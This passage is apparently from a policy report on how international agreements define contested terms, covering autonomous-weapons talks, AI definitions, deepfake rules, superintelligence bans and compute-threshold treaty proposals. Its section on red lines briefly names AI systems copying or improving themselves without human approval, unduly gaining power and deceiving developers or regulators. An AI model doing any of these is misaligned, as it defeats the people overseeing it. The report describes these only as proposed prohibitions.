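Another theory is that states make some weak agreements for show. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War arms control, argues that states create face-saving institutions when they are under outside pressure to act but persistently disagree about whether to do so. The 1978 UNESCO declaration fits this theory well, and the 1947 resolution on war propaganda perhaps does too.

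The effects of adopting vague wording are harder to study, because governments usually save it for the most difficult subjects. If they then ignore a vague clause, either the wording or the subject could be the reason. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) avoids much of this problem by studying an unusual text, the Paris Principles of 1991. These are non-binding guidelines for national human rights institutions, public agencies that monitor rights and often hear complaints. A handful of people who did not represent states decided in three days what to include, so governments had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked.

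Linos and Pegram compared 22 safeguards, such as legal protections for an agency's independence, across 107 countries. They called wording "firm" if it was precise and unconditional, and "flexible" if it was vague, optional or conditional. New agencies were much more likely to have the firmly worded safeguards, in democracies and authoritarian states alike. Flexibly worded safeguards did no better than those the Principles had left out. In authoritarian states they may have become rarer, although this finding is more tentative because it comes from comparing agencies set up before and after the Principles.

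These results are a reason to doubt that a vague clause is a useful first step, although they concern the design of public agencies rather than bans on speech. Vague wording lets governments choose the reading that suits them. They used it to give human rights agencies less protection than the drafters wanted. With a ban on propaganda, they can use it to suppress more speech than many drafters wanted, as socialist governments did with their "peace laws" in the 1950s.

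### What each way of drawing a limit can do

| Way of drawing the limit | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Definition by list | People can tell in advance whether it covers an act, and states need not agree on the general word | It misses new methods, and states fight over what to add |
| Purpose test | It covers new methods and leaves ordinary uses alone | Somebody has to establish the purpose, often without direct evidence |
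| Technical threshold | Anyone with access can measure it | The number may not match the danger, and people can adjust their conduct to avoid it |
| Procedural remedy | Nobody has to rule on truth or motive | It can come too late, and either side can abuse it |

None of the ten attempts produced a technical threshold. The closest is a legal threshold in the cybercrime convention, which treats an offence as a "serious crime" if its maximum sentence is at least four years. This is easy to apply, but a government can bring a speech offence under the convention's rules on sharing evidence just by raising the maximum penalty.

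Definitions that combine methods have done better than those that rely on one. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports a purpose test with lists of chemicals, and the crime of aggression combines a general definition with a list of acts, a test of gravity and limits on the court's jurisdiction. But combining methods isn't always enough. The draft terrorism convention has a purpose test and would add to many existing treaties on specific acts, but states still cannot agree on who is exempt.

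### Expectations for later cases

Three comparisons are too few to prove a general rule, particularly since aggression has produced a definition but no trial at the ICC. They do support some expectations, which talks on autonomous weapons and AI could contradict:

1. States will accept binding rules on named acts or items before they accept a binding general definition. A widely ratified treaty that relied on a general definition alone would count against this.
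2. The strongest military powers will join a treaty with a general definition only if it has broad exemptions, a way to opt out or no court that can judge them without their consent. This would be wrong if several of them accepted compulsory judgment by outsiders.
3. As negotiators get closer on wording, they will argue more about who is exempt and who decides. If they settled those questions and still could not agree on the words, vagueness would deserve more of the blame than it gets here.
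4. States will more readily accept limits that outsiders can count or inspect than limits that depend on truth or intent. The reverse would be evidence that distrust of judges matters less than the history of propaganda suggests.
5. Where a vague term survives in a binding text, governments will use it more against people at home than against other states. Regular rulings between states, based on a shared reading of the term, would contradict this.

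## Autonomous weapons: negotiating a definition since 2014

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that finds and attacks a target without a person choosing that target. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In September 2026, experts from these countries agreed on a description of a "lethal autonomous weapon system". Two months later, the parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty on such weapons.

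### What the November 2026 conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, told the existing group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

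Many governments wanted more. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened as they tried to win over Moscow and Washington:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
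2. On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
3. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

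Russia reportedly objected to both of the phrases that went last. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate does go slightly further than the previous one, because the experts must now draft an instrument and not only "elements" of one. But any party can still block the draft or prevent it from being made binding.

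### Four descriptions of the same weapons

In 2024 the experts began working on a draft known as the rolling text, which their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Much of the argument concerned three verbs: identify, select and engage. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Delegates also disagreed about whether a weapon had to do all three things by itself to meet the definition. If it did, an army might keep a weapon outside the definition by giving an operator a token part in one of them, such as glancing at a screen to confirm that a blip is a vehicle.

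The final report requires all three. The table compares its description with those of the United States, the Red Cross and China.

| Description | What the weapon must do | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Whether an operator can override it; whether it is lethal |
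| Red Cross | Select targets and apply force to them without human intervention | Whether it is lethal; how advanced it is |
| China, working papers of 2018 and 2022 | Be lethal; carry out its whole task without human control; be impossible to stop; attack regardless of conditions and targets; learn in ways that exceed human expectations | A weapon must meet all five conditions |
| Expert group (2026) | Be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with no intervention from its operator, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" | What its designers intended; whether it kills anyone on a given occasion |

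Selecting a target means choosing the particular person or object to attack. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen does not select its target. The American directive therefore treats a weapon as only semi-autonomous if an operator has picked the individual targets or "specific target groups". The expert group adopted a similar exclusion and spent much of its last week arguing about the exclusion's scope.

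The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September, records Norway's understanding of the definition. In Norway's view, an operator who sends a weapon after one vehicle with a known licence plate, or after a particular convoy on a particular road, has chosen the target. An operator who names three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield has not chosen a "group" as the definition uses the word. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair put a similar reading on record before the report was adopted, under which a weapon counts as autonomous if the attackers specify only a class of target, such as enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to decide which ones to hit.

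Israel and Greece also wanted the description to mention lethal force. Denmark objected that the law of war has no lethality test, and Belgium feared that the wording would exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" ones. The compromise mentions loss of life, but a weapon capable of killing remains covered even when it is used only to destroy equipment.

The chair also recorded that "is capable of" governs the whole description, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. This capability test is the opposite of the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It avoids arguments about intentions but covers a great deal of equipment, as Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station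 that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together, so a sensor that might sometimes feed information to an autonomous weapon could arguably count as part of it. States might then have to review the sensor's legality as they would a weapon's.

The description leaves out AI systems that recommend targets to a person, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI, notes that some people think these raise similar concerns.

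### Testing the descriptions on three weapons

A ship's missile defence gun uses radar to detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles once a sailor has switched it to automatic. The crew can turn it off at any time.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area and compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. If it finds a match, it dives at the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

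The third weapon is a hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles for a week, cannot be recalled, and changes its criteria for identifying targets as it gathers data.

| | Ship's gun | Harpy | Hypothetical drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Red Cross | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| China | Not covered: the crew can stop it, and it does not learn | Not covered: it attacks only matching radars, and does not learn | Covered only if it attacks regardless of what the target is |
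| Expert group | Probably covered, since it could shoot down a crewed aircraft | Covered, since it could kill a radar's crew | Covered |

A state can accept a broad definition without giving up the weapons that the definition covers. The American directive, for example, classifies the ship's gun as autonomous but exempts many supervised defensive weapons from the special approval that other autonomous weapons need.

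A narrow definition, by contrast, lets a state support a ban that affects nothing it owns. In April 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Suppose Arvia has 40 ship's guns and 500 munitions like the Harpy. If the ban used China's five conditions, Arvia could join, keep every weapon and criticise Belmora for staying out. It could even deploy the hypothetical drone if the drone could tell a tank from a bus. The law of war probably already forbids using a drone that cannot.

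China's position may be sincere. A ban can be useful before anyone has the weapon, and members of the same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them in war. Weapons that learn unpredictably and cannot be stopped are also among the most frightening that could be built. But a weapon would have to meet all of China's conditions to be banned, so one that met only four would still be outside the ban.

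### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two sets of rules, one banning the worst autonomous weapons and the other limiting the rest. Less would then depend on the definition, because a weapon could meet it without being banned.

Proposals differ on which autonomous weapons to ban. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General proposed banning those that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war, according to Regan's *Autonomous Deadly Weapons*. The Red Cross would ban those that are unpredictable or target people, and strictly limit the rest.

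The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of that December, was more cautious. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for other reasons. It would also prohibit using any whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. These bans mostly restate existing law, so a state could accept them while maintaining that all its weapons were lawful. The Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people would change the law much more, because existing law allows attacks on enemy soldiers.

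The draft's second set of rules was more specific but mostly used "should". Under these rules, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. The hypothetical drone would break this last rule if it began hunting a new kind of vehicle, but perhaps not if it only got better at recognising tanks. The drone cannot be recalled, but it could still satisfy the rule on deactivation with a self-destruct mechanism, which the draft accepted as an alternative.

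The final report is weaker than some states wanted. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and the Red Cross want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013. It has wide appeal, but governments disagree about how much control is meaningful and when a person must exercise it.

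The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in its directive. The December 2025 draft combined judgment and control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 both the chair and Turkey were referring to "control and human judgment", where "human" may no longer apply to "control". Turkey added that this phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. A government can therefore endorse human control without changing how it uses any weapon.

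Sari uses the Harpy to explain the legal problem behind the choice of words. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. People can decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the library of signals and set how close a match must be, but only the munition can check the particular radar it is about to hit. Similarly, someone who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still determine whether the object on a sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

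The Red Cross holds that legal judgments "cannot be delegated to machine processes". In its view, whoever activates the weapon must already be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, which is realistic only with tight limits on targets, area and time. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. Taken literally, the Red Cross's principle would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the Red Cross itself does not claim.

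The Red Cross's approach works better in some places than in others. An officer who activates a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, where the only vessels are enemy warships, can judge most of what might happen. Nobody can do this for a week-long search near a town. For such cases Sari considers three possibilities:

- The weapon could return the decision to a person, which would slow the attack and remove much of the military advantage.
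- It could make the legal assessment itself, but current systems are widely thought incapable of weighing civilian harm against military gain.
- It could break off whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk, which would make it less useful.

Sari advised the experts to leave human control undefined if they could not agree on the details, because a shallow definition could mislead the states applying it. That may be right for a voluntary text, but if a binding one left the term undefined, governments could choose the reading that suited them, as they have with "propaganda for war".

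### The General Assembly and other routes to a treaty

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a minority cannot block its resolutions. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both, while the United States voted for them.

American policy had changed by November 2025, when the United States and Russia both voted against a third text in the UN General Assembly's First Committee. The committee approved it by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The resolution affirms that the UN Charter, the law of war and human rights law apply to these weapons, but like the two earlier resolutions, it does not ban anything.

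A majority in the Assembly could also start negotiations on a treaty, or willing governments could negotiate one among themselves. They did so for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, after talks under the weapons convention disappointed them. Løvold thinks states serious about rules on AI weapons must now do the same. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive.

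Without a veto, supporters could write a much stronger text, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay away. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine treaty. ThePrint notes that several European members have recently withdrawn over the threat from Russia. Even governments that accept a ban may therefore leave when they feel endangered. A treaty without the main military powers could still restrain its members and stigmatise the weapons, but it would not directly limit the armies that worry campaigners most.

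### Whether the definition is the obstacle

The lack of a definition does not seem to have been the main obstacle to negotiations. The experts had agreed on a description in September, but the reported objections in November were to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", not to that description. A better definition would not have answered Russia's arguments either. In September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had "big advantages", including for reducing harm in war.

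The definition may not be settled. Governments accepted it in a text with no legal force, and Turkey did so while insisting that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Some governments would probably reopen the definition if it determined which of their weapons they had to restrict. China, for example, warned during the September debate that one proposed change would bring in many non-autonomous weapons that go off passively, such as those in use since the First World War. That was a reasonable technical objection, but it also concerned which weapons would escape the rules.

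Many governments think a working description is enough to start negotiating. In September 2025 Brazil told the experts on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". By September 2026 more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The argument is that negotiators cannot sensibly finish a definition before they know what it will be used for. A navy might accept a description that covers its missile defence guns if the treaty only requires a trained crew to supervise them, but not if the treaty bans them.

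The existing description is clear enough for a government that says it needs to know what a negotiation covers before joining it. Officials can apply the description to a ship's gun or a Harpy and get a fairly definite answer. Under the convention's consensus rule, the government could also block the final text if what it covered became unacceptable.

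## How AI agreements and treaty proposals define their terms

Governments had much less trouble agreeing on a definition of "AI system" than of "propaganda" or "autonomous weapon". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a definition in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, which might be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content such as text and images. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

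The important word is "infers", which separates AI systems from ordinary software. A payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly wage follows rules that a person wrote out in full, so lawyers usually treat it as ordinary software. A spam filter is an AI system because it has learned from past emails which new ones are probably junk. The 2023 revision added "content" to the list of outputs, which made it clear that chatbots and image generators were included. It also dropped the requirement that humans define the system's objectives.

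The OECD revised its definition of AI while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and expected the EU to use the new version, according to Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*. The EU adopted it in 2024 with small changes of wording, and the Council of Europe used it the same year in a convention on AI and human rights.

Agreeing on a definition of "AI system" was easier because the term does not accuse anyone. The definition also imposes no obligations by itself, so a government can accept that a spam filter is AI without promising to restrict it. But because the definition covers both spam filters and the most powerful models, each law or treaty needs further rules about which systems and users it restricts.

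### The argument over scope

The Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention with the EU and eleven non-member countries. The hardest arguments were about private companies and national security. The United States and some other non-European governments wanted the convention to bind public authorities and let each state decide whether to apply it to companies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too.

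Under the compromise in Article 3, the convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

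Suppose that Belmora joins and chooses "other appropriate measures". Five users then buy the same software for recognising faces.

| User | Does the convention apply? |
|---|---|
| A welfare office checking claimants' identities | Yes |
| A contractor doing these checks for the office | Yes |
| A bank checking its customers | Belmora must address the risks, but decides how |
| The intelligence service, identifying protesters | Not necessarily, if Belmora considers this a matter of national security |
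| The army | No |

The software is an AI system in every row, but whether the protesters are protected depends on "national security", a term the convention does not define.

The EU declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to companies through its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

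The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a Council of Europe member. The Dutch Treaty Database had recorded no other ratification by September. Albania became the 21st signatory in June (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed under President Biden in September 2024, on the day the convention opened for signature (Eunews, 2024). Canada, Japan and Israel have also signed, but China and Russia have not.

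### "Safe", "secure", "trustworthy" and "inclusive"

States have found it much harder to agree on what AI should be like. They have mostly used a few approving adjectives in non-binding texts.

| Text | Main terms | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Safe", "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
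| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024, proposed by the United States | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | Adopted without a vote; China co-sponsored it |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU; China took part in the summit but did not sign |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024, proposed by China | Help for developing countries; an "inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment | Adopted without a vote; the United States co-sponsored it |
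| Paris statement, February 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the United States and Britain declined |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

The American resolution of 2024 comes closest to a definition. It describes safe, secure and trustworthy systems as, among other things, "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and oriented towards sustainable development. These added terms are also broad, so an official could not use them to decide whether a particular chatbot qualifies. The resolution covers only systems "in the non-military domain", which let states avoid their ongoing arguments about autonomous weapons.

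"Safe" and "secure" are especially awkward to translate as a pair because Chinese normally uses one word for both. The British government treated them as different when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. It said the institute would focus on crime and national security and not on bias or freedom of speech, which the government had come to see as part of "safety".

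Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The British government thought the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and insisted that AI must remain free from ideological bias.

The word "inclusive" probably made the disagreement worse. To India and many African governments it means access to computing power, data and training, much as "balance" once meant a fairer supply of news. The Trump administration was then closing federal programmes on diversity, equity and inclusion, and the word suggested those policies. But wording was not the only cause of the dispute, since Vance is unlikely to have accepted strict regulation under another name.

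In New Delhi, the United States again joined other countries in endorsing a declaration. The White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because the declaration relied on voluntary measures.

### Neutral AI and socialist AI

American and Chinese rules show what each government could mean by trustworthy output. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

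China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit "false and harmful information" and content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. China and Russia wanted states to curb similar content in their 2011 code of conduct on information security.

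Both governments object to false output, which is sometimes easy to identify. The American order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, and anyone can check such pictures against the historical record. Neutrality is harder to check, and the order does not treat all viewpoints alike. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma, so a developer that trained a model to favour such policies would have a problem, while one whose model argued against them might not.

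The American and Chinese rules differ greatly in their effect. An American company can ignore the American order and still sell its model to everyone except the federal government, whereas a Chinese company cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot that breaks the Chinese rules. Even so, if both governments signed a promise that AI will be "trustworthy", each could claim that its own rules already fulfilled it.

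China has also made this argument internationally. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and "social order". Apart from the reference to AI, this is close to the 1981 declaration on intervention.

### What makes something a deepfake

Lawmakers have had more success defining deepfakes, partly because they have not tried to define a lie. The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake by how it was made and how it looks or sounds. It is image, audio or video content that AI generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". People who use AI to make a deepfake must usually disclose this, though the duty is lighter for obvious art and satire.

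The table applies this definition to four items about Belmora's grain reserve. As before, the government has secretly sold half of it.

| Item | Deepfake under the AI Act? | Is its message about the grain false? |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic AI video in which the finance minister admits selling half the reserve | Yes | No, although the minister never said it |
| Genuine film of a bread queue in another country, captioned "Belmora today" | No | Yes |
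| An article by a chatbot claiming that the government sold the entire reserve | No, because it is text | Yes |
| An AI cartoon of the minister asleep on a mountain of grain | No, because nobody would think it real | It makes no factual claim |

With the first item, officials can require a label without finding out how much grain is left. That is an advantage over the 1936 broadcasting convention, under which someone had to establish the facts before calling a statement incorrect. A label also leaves the video available to people who want to see it.

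The cost is that the definition misses most ordinary deception. In 2019 a widely shared video made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, sound drunk. Somebody had simply slowed down real footage, which does not require AI. The second and third items in the table might do more harm than the first, and neither is a deepfake. (The AI Act has a separate disclosure rule for some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.)

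The test of appearance also requires some judgment, because a video that fools a distracted teenager may not fool an experienced journalist. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, avoid this problem by covering AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, however unrealistic they are. They require hidden labels in the file's data and, in many cases, labels that people can see or hear. These rules are easier to apply, but labelling every AI-generated cartoon does little to help viewers identify the items that might deceive them.

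### Banning superintelligence

The boldest proposals would prohibit a kind of AI before anyone builds it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

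This wording is clear enough for a petition, but a treaty would need more. A developer cannot be sure that a system will outperform everyone at nearly everything until the system exists, and by then the ban has failed. If tests found that a model beat all humans at 95 percent of the tasks on a list, its owner could dispute whether that counts as "essentially all", or whether the list was the right one. Governments would also have to decide whose agreement counts as a scientific consensus. The statement's supporters can fairly reply that a petition sets a goal and negotiators write the details. Negotiators did write them for blinding lasers, but they could describe the device and its effect on the eyes.

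Since then, the White House under President Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", has begun calling all AI "super intelligence", or SI. That usage includes spam filters, so a ban on super intelligence, read literally, would close down the AI industry.

### Red lines

Other campaigners prefer a list of forbidden behaviour. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They left the choice of red lines to governments, which had not reached an agreement by early December 2026.

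A group of Chinese and Western scientists had proposed specific lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Some are much easier to apply than others:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Testers can try to make a model copy itself to another computer and see whether it succeeds.
- No AI system should "unduly" increase its power and influence. Somebody would have to decide how much is undue.
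- No AI system should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction. Experts can compare what people achieve with and without a model, but they still have to decide what is "substantial".

The scientists' other two lines concerned serious cyberattacks carried out autonomously and models that deceive their developers or regulators about crossing the remaining lines.

Even the line on copying and improvement has a gap. If an AI system writes nearly all the code for its successor and an Arvian engineer presses "approve" every morning without reading it, the developer could say that a human approved each improvement. The experts on autonomous weapons faced a similar problem with operators who only glance at a screen.

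### A treaty that counts computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The draft avoids most of the difficulty of defining "superintelligence" by restricting the inputs to training. Its parties, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also move any group of AI chips equivalent to 16 or more Nvidia H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

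Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

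6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is twelve times MIRI's limit. It is just above 10^25, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. It is well below 10^26, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

A threshold like this appeals to negotiators because it does not depend on anyone's intentions, and two engineers with the same records should calculate roughly the same figure. In principle, inspectors could check that figure against the number of chips and how long they ran.

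### Small models that escape

Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger because it reflects the effort spent on a model rather than what the model can do. If the developer in the example cuts the model to 20 billion parameters and keeps the same training data, the total falls to 2.4 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. The smaller model would normally be weaker, but the developer can recover much of the lost ability by training it partly on answers written by the larger one, a technique called distillation. The developer can also let the model reason for longer when people use it, which adds nothing to the training total.

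DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows that this is a practical problem. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The model was competitive with leading American ones at the time, but its training used about a third of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption.

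| Rule | Threshold | Example with 100 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24, prohibited | Over | Over |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, extra duties | Over | Under |
| California's 2025 law | 10^26, duties for developers | Under | Under |

Under the AI Act, exceeding the computation threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also change the threshold. Its guidelines count computation used to produce artificial training data, so some distillation counts toward the total. These corrections are sensible, but each gives officials more room for judgment and takes away some of the simplicity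 that made a numerical threshold attractive.

MIRI's reply is stricter. It sets the limit far below what the leading developers were already using, so that a more efficient method would not immediately produce a dangerous model. It sets a separate, lower limit for post-training (the further training done after the main run). A technical body could lower the limits as methods improved. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training.

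That last measure is logical, because a better algorithm can produce a forbidden capability with a permitted amount of computation. But it requires someone to read a mathematics paper and judge whether it advances AI, which even its authors may not know. Counting chips was supposed to avoid such judgments. A government could also use the rule against scientists it distrusts. In the United States, restricting publication would raise the same constitutional objection as the earlier proposals on propaganda did.

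### Talks between governments in 2026

None of these proposals for a ban has become a negotiating text between states, and the UN has chosen discussion instead. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both promised in the Global Digital Compact. It scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. The Dialogue's co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments can take part without agreeing on a definition.

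The United States objected even to the panel, which its delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It may have been possible because it covered one act, the decision to use nuclear weapons, and set one requirement, human control. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the governments agreed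 during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

The United States and China used different names for the dialogue they announced after a September summit in Washington. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announced a communication channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and announced a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

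This difference is harmless as long as both names refer to the same technology. The two governments have had worse problems with a shared phrase, "strategic stability", which they endorsed in May while defining it differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. One Chinese scholar, quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested talks on terminology, alongside exchanges on testing and joint exercises.

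After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

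The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more specific account of what the leaders had agreed about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone choosing a single tank would fall under the first phrase but probably not the second.

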